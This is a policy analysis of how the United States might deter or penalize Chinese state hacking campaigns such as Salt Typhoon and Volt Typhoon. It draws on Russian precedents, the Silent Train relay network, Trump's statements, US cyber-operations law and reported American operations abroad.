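Someone who accepts that governments spy on each other's officials might still object to the theft of call records from over a million phone users. Brett Leatherman of the FBI said that Salt Typhoon's targeting was "indiscriminate" and went "well outside the norms of cyberspace operations" (quoted in TechRepublic's *Salt Typhoon Cyber Spies Breached 80+ Nations, FBI Warns*). Ashley Ruiz, writing in War on the Rocks in May 2026, sees the campaign as part of a change in how China gathers intelligence. Besides looking for a few closely guarded secrets, as spies traditionally do, China increasingly collects ordinary data in bulk and combines it, hoping to act on the results faster than an adversary can respond.

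American officials have been inconsistent about whether scale makes spying unacceptable. Clapper half admired China for taking millions of personnel records, but when the Treasury sanctioned Russia over SolarWinds, it cited the "scope and scale" of the operation. Nobody has proposed a number of victims at which spying stops being acceptable, and any limit on bulk collection would be awkward for the NSA, whose own bulk collection Snowden exposed.

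Lonergan and Poznansky claim that spying of this kind is accepted and, separately, that threats won't stop it. The scale of Salt Typhoon is a good objection to the first claim but not to the second. It may even strengthen the second, since more intelligence is worth more to China and would take a heavier penalty to outweigh. Someone who finds Salt Typhoon outrageous could still conclude that defense is the best response.

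### Why threats may work against pre-positioning

Volt Typhoon's access is valuable mainly for what China could do with it later. The disruption that the United States most wants to prevent hasn't happened, so Lonergan and Poznansky see "a window for deterrence". They don't expect China to use the access deliberately outside a crisis or war with the United States. The most important task is therefore to deter the war itself, and hacking is only one part of that problem.

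In 2021 criminals locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the American East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline down. Martin asks readers to imagine such an attack as dozens or hundreds of failures like that at once, with no criminals to pay off because the aim is political. Since China hasn't done this, he writes, there is nothing yet to punish or retaliate for. He argues that Washington should warn Beijing that disruption would bring severe consequences, and keep its own offensive hackers ready.

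Martin calls the access "digital booby traps", which is slightly misleading because a booby trap is a device the attacker leaves behind. Volt Typhoon mostly kept stolen passwords, so someone would have to log back in to do the damage. A utility that notices the theft and changes every password can remove much of the access, but few utilities notice.

Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, argues in the Lawfare podcast *Can Chinese Cyber Operations Be Deterred, with Dakota Cary* (Lostri, Cary and Patja, 2024) that threats should aim to deter China from using the access rather than from acquiring it. Cary attributes Volt Typhoon to the PLA and expects the break-ins to continue, because armed forces try to give their leaders options, just as they build missiles without planning to fire them at once. Public accusations don't help much. In leaked chats, people at the hacking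 contractor i-Soon brag about US indictments.

The United States could instead try to make the break-ins fail, but Cary thinks that for at least the next decade, many victims won't be able to keep intruders out. A town's water company would have to keep out a military organization with tens of thousands of people working on the problem. Cary wants American analysts to work out when Chinese leaders would decide to attack civilian infrastructure. They might do it before a war, to delay American forces or keep the United States out, or during a war that was going badly. Washington has different means of influencing each decision.

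### Military and civilian targets

Lonergan and Poznansky borrow a distinction from nuclear strategy between "counterforce" attacks, which hit an enemy's armed forces, and "countervalue" attacks, which hit its population. In Volt Typhoon's case, a counterforce attack would disrupt bases and other infrastructure that American forces need to mobilize. A countervalue attack would cut off services to ordinary people to cause chaos and put pressure on the government.

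They expect deterrence to fail for the military targets. If Xi invades Taiwan believing that the United States will fight, he has already accepted a war, and a further threat about hacking is unlikely to stop him from slowing American forces by any means available. The military should assume that a cyberattack will come, clear intruders out beforehand and have backups ready. It is better placed to do this than a town's water company because it has money and a duty to keep operating. Cary mentions plans to power bases with small nuclear reactors so that they don't depend on the local grid.

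Fear of a backlash may restrain China from attacking civilian targets. Cutting off Americans' water might frighten them into staying out of a war over Taiwan, but Lonergan and Poznansky think it could just as plausibly make them want to fight. Russia's experience in Ukraine fits the second possibility. A Carnegie Endowment paper found that Russian cyberattacks seem to have produced a "digital rally-round-the-flag effect", much as bombing civilians tended to do in earlier wars. But Ukrainians were defending their own country, and Americans might react differently to hardship over an island thousands of miles away. The Carnegie paper also casts doubt on whether military threats can deter such attacks, and puts more weight on helping civilians cope with them.

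Washington could also threaten to do the same to China, which Waltz and others call "mutually assured disruption". If American leaders didn't want to harm Chinese civilians, they could threaten something that the Communist Party values more, such as its control over what information enters the country. Either threat would work only if Beijing believed beforehand that the United States could carry it out. Convincing Beijing is hard, because showing China which systems American hackers can reach would help China shut them out.

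A more basic difficulty is that many targets are both military and civilian. In January 2025 a former military planner told the House Committee on Homeland Security, in testimony published by FDD (2025), a Washington research institute, that US intelligence officials expected China to use its access both to disrupt military logistics and to cause panic by cutting off electricity and water. A port can handle both tanks and groceries, and a base may draw its power from the same grid as the town next to it. If China attacked the port for military reasons, it could still leave the town short of food, and Washington would have to decide whether its threat about civilian targets applied. The distinction works best at the extremes, such as a base's own network or a water plant far from any base.

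### The Russian precedent

Lonergan and Poznansky point out that China isn't the first rival to get into American infrastructure. In March 2018 the US government accused Russia of breaking into organizations in sectors including energy, nuclear power, water and aviation. The Council on Foreign Relations' database entry on the case, *Targeting of U.S. energy and other critical infrastructure sectors* (2018), dates the activity to at least 2014 and classes it as espionage. According to slides from a CISA briefing, the hackers broke into small suppliers with weak security and used them to reach power companies.

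In March 2022 the United States unsealed an August 2021 indictment of three officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, over a hacking campaign against the energy industry. The officers belonged to Center 16, and security companies call that unit's hackers Dragonfly or Berserk Bear. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the hackers hid malware in software updates for industrial equipment and got it onto more than 17,000 devices. They later sent deceptive emails to more than 3,300 people and reached the office network of a nuclear power plant in Kansas.

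Many people feared that Russia would use its access when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. As of February 2025, Lonergan and Poznansky knew of no sign that it had done so against the United States. In Computer Weekly's *Russia focuses cyber attacks on Ukraine rather than West despite rising tension*, Paul Chichester, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, likewise said that Russia had not responded to growing military aid to Ukraine with cyberattacks. But the break-ins never stopped. NSA's joint advisory *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (July 2026) warns that Center 16 is still getting into critical infrastructure networks, but reports no disruption.

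So a state can hold this kind of access for years, even through a serious confrontation, without using it. It is unclear from this precedent why Russia held back. American threats may have deterred it, or it may have seen no benefit in provoking a country that wasn't fighting it directly. The second reason wouldn't apply to China if it were fighting American forces, as it might well be in a war over Taiwan.

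Events in Poland have since made the precedent less reassuring. On December 29, 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's national cyber response team, CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson. The hackers had spent a long time inside the heating plant's network, stealing information about its operations, before they tried to wipe its data and security software stopped them. At the wind and solar farms, they damaged control equipment and the grid operator lost contact with the sites, but the electricity kept flowing.

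They did more at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people. They shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system there, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The operators reacted quickly, and nobody lost heat.

CERT Polska linked the December attacks to Dragonfly because the hackers' servers and routers overlapped heavily with that group's, and noted that no one had publicly tied Dragonfly to a destructive attack before. The Hacker News (2026) reported that two security companies, ESET and Dragos, attributed the attacks with moderate confidence to a different Russian state group, Sandworm. If CERT Polska is right, the group in Lonergan and Poznansky's example has moved from holding access to sabotage, though it remains an example of restraint if the companies are right. On either account, Russian state hackers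 tried to wreck energy equipment in a NATO country that Russia was not at war with. China may be more cautious, but the attack is a reason to doubt that states always wait for a war of their own before using their access.

### What happens to the access

If the US only deters China from using its access, China will keep much of that access. Lonergan and Poznansky would remove intruders from military targets, and Martin wants better detection everywhere. But if Cary is right about small utilities, many civilian systems will stay open to Chinese hackers for years, protected by little except Beijing's belief that the consequences of an attack would be too severe.

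China may also benefit from the access without attacking. CFR's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* argues that the access could constrain American decisions in a future confrontation. A president who knows that several cities might lose power may hesitate to send ships to Taiwan. Cary cites research on Chinese military thinking which holds that cyber capabilities deter others only if a country shows them. If so, American warnings about Volt Typhoon may have helped China deter the United States by publicizing its capabilities. Lonergan and Poznansky recognize that China might attack infrastructure to coerce the United States, but they give less attention to the pressure that the access alone creates.

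Sometimes the hackers also get information. Volt Typhoon spent nearly a year in the operational technology (OT) network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, according to CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*. The hackers sought data on operating procedures and the layout of the grid. Cary's claim that such access has no intelligence value is too strong, but this information would mostly be useful for planning an attack.

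Martin's claim that there is nothing to punish is true of disruption, but breaking into a power company is already a crime. The charges against the three FSB officers included conspiracy to damage an energy facility, and the Justice Department stressed that the access would have let Russia disrupt systems "at a future time of its choosing". So the United States was willing to prosecute people over access that, as far as anyone knew, Russia had never used. The prosecution doesn't seem to have changed much, as Cary would probably have predicted. Center 16 was still breaking into infrastructure four years after the charges became public.

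Martin recommends warning China, but Uren doubts that Beijing hears such warnings clearly. *When Do Cyber Campaigns Cross a Line?* (Uren, 2025) describes American concerns about Volt Typhoon as "lost in the noise" of disputes over tariffs, minerals and AI technology. A warning to China also does nothing to stop anyone else who finds the same weaknesses. Martin worries that less cautious attackers eventually will, which is partly why he considers defense at home the most urgent task. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Redlines and China* proposes going further and refusing to tolerate even the presence of Chinese hackers in systems that have no espionage value.

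## The view that China should pay a price for pre-positioning, or for both

Some specialists want the US to penalize China for gaining Volt Typhoon's access in the first place, because they think deterring only its use concedes too much. Others would penalize large-scale spying as well. Both groups favor what American policy documents call cost imposition, which means using sanctions, trade measures, takedowns or counter-hacking until China decides that its hacking campaigns are no longer worth it.

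### A red line around systems with nothing worth spying on

Elizabeth Vish made the narrower proposal in an op-ed for the Institute for Security and Technology, published in May 2026 as Trump met Xi in Beijing. The United States would announce that it no longer tolerates access to systems that have "zero espionage value" and could only be useful for harming civilians. It would then penalize China for such access, whatever the hackers intended.

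Officials who accuse a government of preparing sabotage normally have to say why its hackers were in a network. In February 2024, CISA, NSA and FBI inferred Volt Typhoon's purpose, arguing that the group's choice of targets and its behavior did not fit traditional espionage. Beijing can always deny such an inference, and an ally nervous about Chinese retaliation can call it unproven. Under Vish's rule, officials would instead point to the system the hackers entered, roughly as the owner of a fenced yard can accuse a stranger of trespass without showing what the stranger was planning. The controller that opens and closes valves at a water plant holds no diplomatic correspondence or call records, so a foreign government has no accepted reason to be logged in to it.

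Investigators would still have to show that the intruder worked for China, and somebody would have to decide which systems have no espionage value. The controls of a water plant or an electrical substation would clearly qualify, and railway signals probably would too. Phone companies would not, so the rule would leave out most of what Salt Typhoon did. It would also leave out much of what Volt Typhoon has done, because that group's victims include defense contractors, government agencies and universities that do military research, and any intelligence service would want their files.

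A utility's office network, where the agencies mostly found Volt Typhoon, is a harder case. It holds staff emails, contracts, customer records and diagrams of the plant. If "zero" is taken strictly, the network arguably has some espionage value, so the rule would exempt it. Vish could reply that a diagram of a small town's water plant is useful only to someone who wants to break it, but that reply again depends on the intruder's purpose.

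The words about civilians cause a similar problem where a power company also supplies a naval base. Access to the company's controls could be used to delay ships, which is a military aim, so it isn't true that the access could *only* harm civilians. Vish, who complains in the op-ed about Chinese hackers in power grids and transport generally, surely doesn't mean to exempt such companies. Washington could settle many of these cases by publishing a list of protected systems, though China might read the list as permission to enter everything else.

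Presence is also hard to establish. An investigator may find nothing when nobody is logged in, yet hackers with stolen passwords could get in the next morning. Vish writes about hackers who keep the ability to disrupt infrastructure, which suggests that holding stolen passwords would be enough to break the rule. To prove a violation, the victim would have to know that the hackers had taken the passwords.

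Vish wants penalties to be proportionate, transparent, easy to turn on and off, and coordinated with close allies. Suggestions include stricter enforcement of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which restricts imports linked to forced labor in China's Xinjiang region, and intercepting more of the sanctioned oil bound for China. Either would probably hurt more than freezing a small contractor's American assets. But to turn a penalty off at the right moment, Washington would need to know that the hackers had left, and American investigators often don't know. It would also look strange to relax enforcement of a forced-labor law because Chinese hackers had left the networks of water plants.

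Sven Herpig, a researcher at the European think tank interface, proposed something similar six months later. *Not Out of Control* (Herpig 2026) recommends that governments state publicly that merely holding access to critical infrastructure will have consequences. Herpig would also hold China responsible by default for its share of any campaign linked to the country, without first requiring proof that the government ordered the particular break-in. That would help with a weak point in Vish's case, which describes the intruders as Chinese military hackers and compares them to soldiers physically preparing to sabotage American infrastructure. The public evidence that the PLA ran Volt Typhoon is thin, but under Herpig's approach it would make little difference whether the intruders were soldiers or contractors.

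### Making China pay for spying as well

Mike Waltz wanted to impose consequences for both campaigns, though he thought the "time bombs" were worse than the data theft. The Trump administration later made imposing such consequences part of its formal policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026), the White House released the six-pillar President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America on March 6, 2026.

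In the first pillar of its strategy, "Shape Adversary Behavior", the White House (2026) promised to use all of the government's defensive and offensive cyber operations, and to give private companies incentives to find and disrupt adversaries' networks. Security Careers Help's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America 2026* quotes a pledge to "pursue hackers and spies, and sanction lawless foreign hacking companies". The pledge makes spies targets in their own right, and Sichuan Juxinhe, the contractor the Treasury sanctioned over Salt Typhoon, is the sort of company it describes.

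The Congressional Research Service found that each of the six pillars mirrors earlier government policy, so the strategy is less new than its language suggests. Vish notes that the United States has long tried to combine penalties with better defenses, but finds the 2026 wording fiercer than that of any past strategy. The larger change is in defense. Biden's 2023 strategy emphasized mandatory security requirements for critical infrastructure and tried to shift liability to the makers of insecure software, and the new strategy departs from both, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The administration was relying more on threats while asking less of the companies that China hacks.

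In *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China*, Matthew Ferren called the strategy "strikingly short" and doubted that the administration was ready for the threats it faced. Ferren co-wrote the 2023 strategy, so he is not a neutral judge, but he does support imposing costs. He and his colleagues made it the second of four pillars in a September 2026 plan for the Council on Foreign Relations, which they wrote after a study group had met for a year.

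Their first pillar is better information, because the government can't see much of what Chinese hackers are doing. The plan would require large technology companies to share what they know and would put sensors on the systems that control physical infrastructure. The second pillar would direct offensive cyber operations at Chinese campaigns and their supporting infrastructure, including relay networks, increase the number of court-authorized takedowns, and prepare sanctions, export controls and joint measures with allies. The third would make technology vendors liable for insecure products, use AI to fix flaws before attackers find them, and set compulsory security standards for critical sectors. The fourth would restore the federal government's capacity to carry out the other three. The plan's position on compulsory standards is closer to that of Ciaran Martin, who opposes retaliation for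 Salt Typhoon, than to the White House's.

Ferren, Segal and Doshi call political and economic spying an enduring challenge, but treat the large-scale compromise of civilian infrastructure as new and particularly dangerous. They write that China's goal in these networks is "not simply espionage". But they count telecommunications networks as civilian infrastructure, along with water and power, so Salt Typhoon's targets also fall in the category they consider particularly dangerous.

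They also largely drop the distinction in their remedies, directing the takedowns and offensive operations at Chinese campaigns in general and not reserving sanctions for pre-positioning. That makes practical sense for takedowns, since spies and saboteurs can share a relay network. It makes less sense for sanctions, which are supposed to signal what China should stop doing. A penalty for "Chinese hacking" gives Beijing little idea which kind of hacking it would have to give up to get the penalty lifted.

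The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington research institute, made a case for penalties that depends less on the hackers' aims. It described Salt Typhoon as one of the most severe breaches of American telecommunications and warned that without a new approach, Chinese groups would continue to "spy, steal, and sabotage with near impunity". It also considered Asian allies, which have much less influence over Beijing than the United States does. Washington can hardly ask them to confront China over hacking if it won't do so itself.

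### The agreement of 2015

Everyone who wants to penalize China assumes that it would change its conduct if the penalties were severe enough. The best evidence for this is the agreement on commercial hacking that Obama and Xi reached in September 2015 under the threat of US sanctions. Each promised that his government would not conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage.

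Commercial hacking did decline, but the security company FireEye, which tracked dozens of Chinese groups, reported in 2016 that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The American charges against five PLA officers in May 2014 could have contributed. So could Xi's reorganization of the armed forces and campaign against corruption, which made it riskier for officers to hack companies on the side. By late 2018, American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the agreement.

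Herpig nevertheless regards 2015 as the one time Beijing corrected how its hackers operate. Herpig argues that sustained pressure brought this about by putting the whole relationship with China at risk, but that the effect later faded.

The agreement is weaker evidence about Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon because it didn't cover spying for national security or hidden access to infrastructure. Obama also had the advantage that the United States said it didn't steal commercial secrets itself. A demand that China stay out of American water plants might have a similar advantage if American hackers were willing to stay out of Chinese ones.

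Penalties on Beijing might achieve little if it couldn't rein in China's hacker-for-hire industry, which a senior FBI official has said is out of control. Herpig disagrees. In more than twenty cases since 2021, Chinese authorities have suspended or barred leading hacking and security firms from military contracts, always over how the firms had won the contracts rather than how they hacked. The government has also cracked down on online fraud at scale. It therefore has the means to discipline its contractors, but seems not to have wanted to do so for their hacking. This record is consistent with a government that would act if the consequences of tolerating the hacking were serious enough, though it doesn't show how serious they would have to be.

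### After the takedown of the KV Botnet

Volt Typhoon is a more recent test, though mainly of takedowns and public blame. Lumen exposed the KV Botnet in December 2023. The operators used one part of it, known as JDY, to scan for possible targets. Lumen recorded in a follow-up that JDY stopped operating for about fifteen days after the exposure and then resumed. By then the group was already building a replacement for the botnet.

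Lumen's *Silent Train* (October 28, 2026) describes the replacement. Lumen carries a large amount of internet traffic, so researchers at its Black Lotus Labs can see which devices connect to which. They followed the relays for three years, worked out which organizations the hackers were reaching through them, and warned hundreds of victims. Some of the victims then investigated their own systems. They confirmed four campaigns that used zero-days, which are flaws the manufacturer doesn't yet know about, and found a likely fifth.

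According to the security company Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #18* (2026), a connection through Silent Train usually started at a rented server outside the United States, ran through hacked routers and modems in other countries, and ended at a hacked device inside the United States. In later operations that last device was often a home Wi-Fi router. The hackers used each chain against a single target and then discarded it. Sessions lasted about four hours on average, but many took less than ten minutes. The hackers tested new kinds of device abroad before using them in the United States. They added roughly one kind each quarter and had used more than 27 kinds by October 2026.

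Volt Typhoon targeted products that companies use to manage many computers or network connections from one place. *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (Zorz, 2026) lists Versa Director, N-able N-central, Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN and VeloCloud Orchestrator. An intruder who controls one of these doesn't have to search a network machine by machine for an administrator's password. If the product belongs to a firm that runs other companies' computers, the intruder may reach all of that firm's customers.

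Lumen attributes the network to Volt Typhoon without qualification. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the published report lists device types but not addresses, which would have been out of date by the time anyone looked them up. Two findings support the attribution. Cisco Talos, another security team, tracked a group that was exploiting the same Cisco flaw and whose infrastructure overlapped considerably with Silent Train. The operators also worked Monday to Friday, between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m. Chinese time, though Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia share that time zone.

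The victims were concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas, which suggests that the hackers were interested in the large military bases, defense contractors and satellite companies there. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, told Zetter (*Silent Train*, 2026) that the hackers also copied documents about military operations, and that he considered the campaign both pre-positioning and espionage. Under Vish's rule, Washington could penalize only part of the campaign.

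Lumen first saw Silent Train operating consistently in November 2023, a month before the FBI began cleaning the KV Botnet's routers, so the takedown did not produce it. The hackers had evidently planned for the loss of the botnet. After the takedown, they used Silent Train more and spread its chains to new devices and countries.

The takedown did make the group's work harder. Horka told Kapko that the group devotes considerable effort just to making important operations difficult to discover and trace. Zero-days are valuable too, since a manufacturer can patch one as soon as somebody notices it. China seems to have put in the effort, used up the zero-days and continued. It also ended up with something harder for American authorities to disrupt because, as Horka put it, "there isn't one network to take down". Takedowns can still slow individual operations, but after the KV Botnet takedown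 it is hard to believe that they will persuade China to stop.

### Salt Typhoon after the sanctions

Salt Typhoon's activity also continued after the US responded. The FBI still described the threat as ongoing in February 2026, thirteen months after the Treasury sanctioned Juxinhe. That year, Norway's domestic security service reported that the group had compromised network devices at Norwegian organizations.

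This is weaker evidence than Silent Train. A warning from 2026 may describe a break-in from before the sanctions, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies can tell whether the group is more or less active than it would otherwise have been. The sanctions also covered only one of the three contractors the agencies have named. At most, the record shows that penalizing one company didn't end the campaign.

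### Whether the costs were large enough to count

Advocates of penalizing China acknowledge that American measures have failed so far. Ferren, Segal and Doshi write that American attempts to deter China have not changed its behavior, and that offensive operations have disrupted individual campaigns without seriously reducing what Beijing can do. They argue that Washington has never imposed penalties severe enough, for long enough, to learn whether they would work.

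The complaint predates the exposure of either campaign. In February 2022 the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider told a congressional commission that the United States had come close to credible retaliation but had "always stopped short" of threatening anything beyond sanctions or tit-for-tat hacking, as Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported. That summer a Council on Foreign Relations (2022) task force titled one of its three findings "A Failure to Impose Costs". In November 2026 Herpig made much the same point, arguing that China has tolerated governments naming, indicting and sanctioning its hackers and taking down their networks, while governments have made little use of the economic and diplomatic channels to which China has reacted in the past.

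Washington has been inconsistent as well as cautious. Vish cites Biden's warning to Russia in mid-2021 that it would face countermeasures if it kept sheltering ransomware gangs. By early 2022 the administration was using its penalties to deter, and then punish, the invasion of Ukraine. Ransomware attacks on American infrastructure had surged again by 2023, but the administration never imposed the countermeasures. The reported decision to shelve sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security for the sake of a trade truce is similar, since a more pressing matter again took priority over carrying out the threat.

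On the flight home from the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump told reporters what he had said to Xi about hacking: "We do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about". Adam Segal quotes the remark in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China* and thinks that equating the two countries in this way undermines any attempt to deter Beijing. Trump was admitting what Martin and others assume about American spying, but the remark would have given a Chinese official little reason to think that he considered Volt Typhoon a special offense.

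So the reply is largely right about the past, because one sanctioned contractor and a series of takedowns are little evidence of what broad trade measures would do. But the theory's supporters could use the same reply to dismiss any evidence, since they can always say that the last penalty was too small. Herpig avoids this by naming results that would change the assessment, including a measurable change in China's behavior after a group of governments had imposed penalties together. If several governments did that for a few years and the break-ins continued, the case for penalties would be much weaker.

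Such a test would be expensive because China can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. Segal acknowledges that some of the Council's recommendations carry real risks of retaliation. Herpig proposes that willing governments agree in advance to share the cost of any Chinese counter-pressure. That would make the threat more credible, but the governments would have to accept possible losses to their own industries before they knew whether the policy worked. They would probably be easier to persuade in response to intrusions into water plants than to the theft of telephone records, because many of them collect telephone records themselves.

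Some of the measures don't depend on changing Beijing's mind. Segal describes offensive operations against Chinese hacking networks mainly as a way to gain time for reforms at home. On that view, a takedown that delays the hackers by a few weeks is useful even if they come back, provided the utilities and phone companies use the time to make those reforms. The Council's plan would require them to do so, but the White House has moved away from such requirements.

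## The view that both governments do both

The United States spies on China and, according to considerable public evidence, also prepares to disrupt other countries' infrastructure. Critics conclude that Washington can't condemn either practice without inviting Beijing to demand that American hackers stop too. Martin, Lonergan and Poznansky accept this about spying. If it also holds for preparing for sabotage, Volt Typhoon is harder to present as a special offense. President Trump has publicly come close to the view that both governments do both. Chinese officials accuse the United States of both practices and deny that China does either.

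### Trump's statements

In June 2025 Maria Bartiromo of Fox News asked Trump how he could trust China in trade talks when it had hacked American telecom systems and stolen intellectual property. "You don't think we do that to them? We do," Trump replied, according to The Independent's *Trump leaves Maria Bartiromo speechless after suggesting US is hacking China*. As a comment on Salt Typhoon, this is close to Martin's position. But Bartiromo had also mentioned trade secrets, which the United States has long said it doesn't steal for its companies. Trump probably wasn't responding to each accusation, but a Chinese official could quote his reply as an admission to all of them.

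In April 2026 Bartiromo asked him what response he was considering to a major cyberattack that the FBI had attributed to China. "They do it to us, we do it to them," he said, according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) of the interview. He wouldn't say when the United States had last carried out such an attack. When she asked whether the one attributed to China would go unanswered, he said he would "address things" but that "it is what it is".

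On May 15, 2026, flying home from Beijing, Trump told reporters that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi and that Xi had brought up American attacks on China. He compared the matter to spying, and a reporter asked whether he meant the spying or the infrastructure. Trump said he meant spying, according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), and added that "we spy like hell on them, too". The reporter then asked about code that China was putting into American infrastructure for use in a conflict. Trump answered, "Well, you don't know that," and said he would like to see it. He immediately conceded that "it's very possible that they do, and we're doing things to them".

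Trump's own agencies had concluded with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing for disruption rather than spying. He first treated that finding as unproven, then half accepted it and described the intrusions as something both countries do. The wording of the question may explain some of his doubt, because Volt Typhoon rarely installed code and there isn't much to show him. Even so, Chinese diplomats can now quote him when the US complains about Volt Typhoon.

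Defense One's *Trump says he and Xi talked US, Chinese cyberattacks, spying* (2026) called the remarks a rare public acknowledgment of secret American efforts to monitor China. The remarks are weaker evidence that the United States has access to Chinese infrastructure, because "doing things" could mean almost anything.

The remarks don't seem to have changed what the rest of the government does. In August the Justice Department accused China again, this time over the QTFY hacking platforms, according to CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026). On August 26 Trump himself declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment in the electric grid and described the grid as a target for hostile governments. An AFP reporter asked about the declaration at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's press conference the next day (*Foreign Ministry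 Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on August 27, 2026*, 2026).

### What American law allows

The best official evidence of American preparation is a federal statute, the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. In a 2018 amendment, Congress affirmed that the armed forces may operate in cyberspace where no fighting is going on. It listed "preparation of the environment" among the purposes of these operations, and American officials use almost the same phrase for what Volt Typhoon did.

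The amendment also defines a clandestine cyber operation as one that the military intends to keep secret and conducts for a permitted purpose, such as carrying out an approved military plan "in anticipation of hostilities". The definition also covers "associated preparatory actions". Much of it would describe, in neutral terms, what American agencies accuse Volt Typhoon of doing.

Congress also made these operations easier to approve. Before an American intelligence agency secretly tries to influence events abroad, the president must normally sign a document called a finding and notify the congressional intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* explains that operations the Pentagon classes as traditional military activity, or as preparation of the environment, go through different oversight even when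 they closely resemble covert action. The 2018 amendment classes clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activity. The defense secretary briefs the congressional defense committees each quarter on the previous quarter's operations, so Congress may learn of one only after it has happened.

A later law, from 2022, covers retaliation. If the president determines that a foreign power is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" on the US government or critical infrastructure, he can send Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, into foreign networks to deter or stop it. Lawyers could argue about whether Volt Typhoon's intrusions count as "attacks", since they have disrupted nothing.

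These laws establish that American forces may prepare in this way, but they don't show where the forces have done so. The 2018 amendment names no country or target and authorizes no specific operation. It is also domestic law, so it doesn't settle what international law allows. An identical Chinese law would do little to reassure the utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that Volt Typhoon broke into.

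### What reporters have described

Most of what the public knows about particular American operations comes from journalists and unnamed officials. *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazzetti and Sanger, 2016), a New York Times article, described Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and crucial parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and war followed. The makers of the documentary *Zero Days* had learned of the plan from participants, and the newspaper confirmed the outlines through its own interviews. The White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence director's office declined to comment.

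At their height, the preparations involved thousands of American personnel, cost tens of millions of dollars, and included placing implants in Iranian networks. Implants are hidden software that could monitor a network or, if the president gave the order, attack it. The NSA's hackers were responsible for breaking into a vast number of networks and maintaining access, and Cyber Command would have carried out the attack.

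The Obama administration shelved Nitro Zeus after the 2015 nuclear deal. Herb Lin, a cyber policy specialist at Stanford, asked in *What Do We Do In the Aftermath of a Planned Cyberattack* (2016) what had become of the implants. He guessed that the United States had most likely left them in place.

Sanger and Perlroth (2019), in *U.S. Escalates Online Attacks on Russia's Power Grid*, reported that the United States was putting computer code inside Russia's electric grid. Their full account, carried by the NZ Herald, dates American reconnaissance of the grid's control systems to at least 2012. Officials told them that by 2019 the United States had moved on to placing "potentially crippling malware". Some officials called this a signal to Moscow, and others said it would let the United States respond if Putin became more aggressive. The operations appeared to rest on the 2018 amendment. The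 reporters found no evidence that the United States had turned off any power.

Trump called the report treason and said it was untrue. Before publication, officials at his National Security Council had told the newspaper that they had no national security concerns about the details. The reporters thought this might mean that Washington wanted Russia to notice. Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, compared the operation to anchoring warships within sight of another country's shore.

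In January 2026 the United States may have gone further and used such access. Trump said the lights of Caracas went out "due to a certain expertise we have" during the raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026). General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, credited Cyber Command and Space Command with helping to clear the way but didn't mention the power supply. US officials later told the New York Times that cyberattacks had caused the outages, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*.

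But Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes photographs and videos of heavy physical damage at at least three Venezuelan substations, so hacking probably doesn't explain the whole blackout. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defense institute RUSI, also finds that the hackers' contribution remains unclear.

According to OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing with leading AI companies how to automate reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks. The military would build the weaknesses it found into its war plans, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Department of Defense Begins Developing AI Weapons to Penetrate Chinese Networks*. The talks suggest that American planners regard Chinese utilities as possible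 targets, but they concerned tools the Pentagon didn't yet have, and reconnaissance of a network is different from holding access to it.

David Sanger co-wrote both the Iranian and the Russian reports, and most of the officials they cite are anonymous, which weakens the press evidence. Still, the reports fit what Congress wrote into law in 2018, and they are detailed enough that it would be odd to assume the United States never pre-positions.

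### What China accuses the United States of

In April 2025 police in the Chinese city of Harbin named three people they said had hacked the Asian Winter Games for the NSA when the city hosted them that February. Fortune (2025) noted that the police didn't explain how they had obtained the names. The police also accused the NSA of attacking energy, transport, water and telecom systems in the surrounding province. City News Service's *Chinese police put 3 US operatives on wanted list over cyberattacks* reports their claim that the NSA sent encrypted data to certain Windows computers in the province during the Games. Investigators suspected this was an attempt to activate backdoors planted earlier. If they were right, planting those backdoors would count as pre-positioning.

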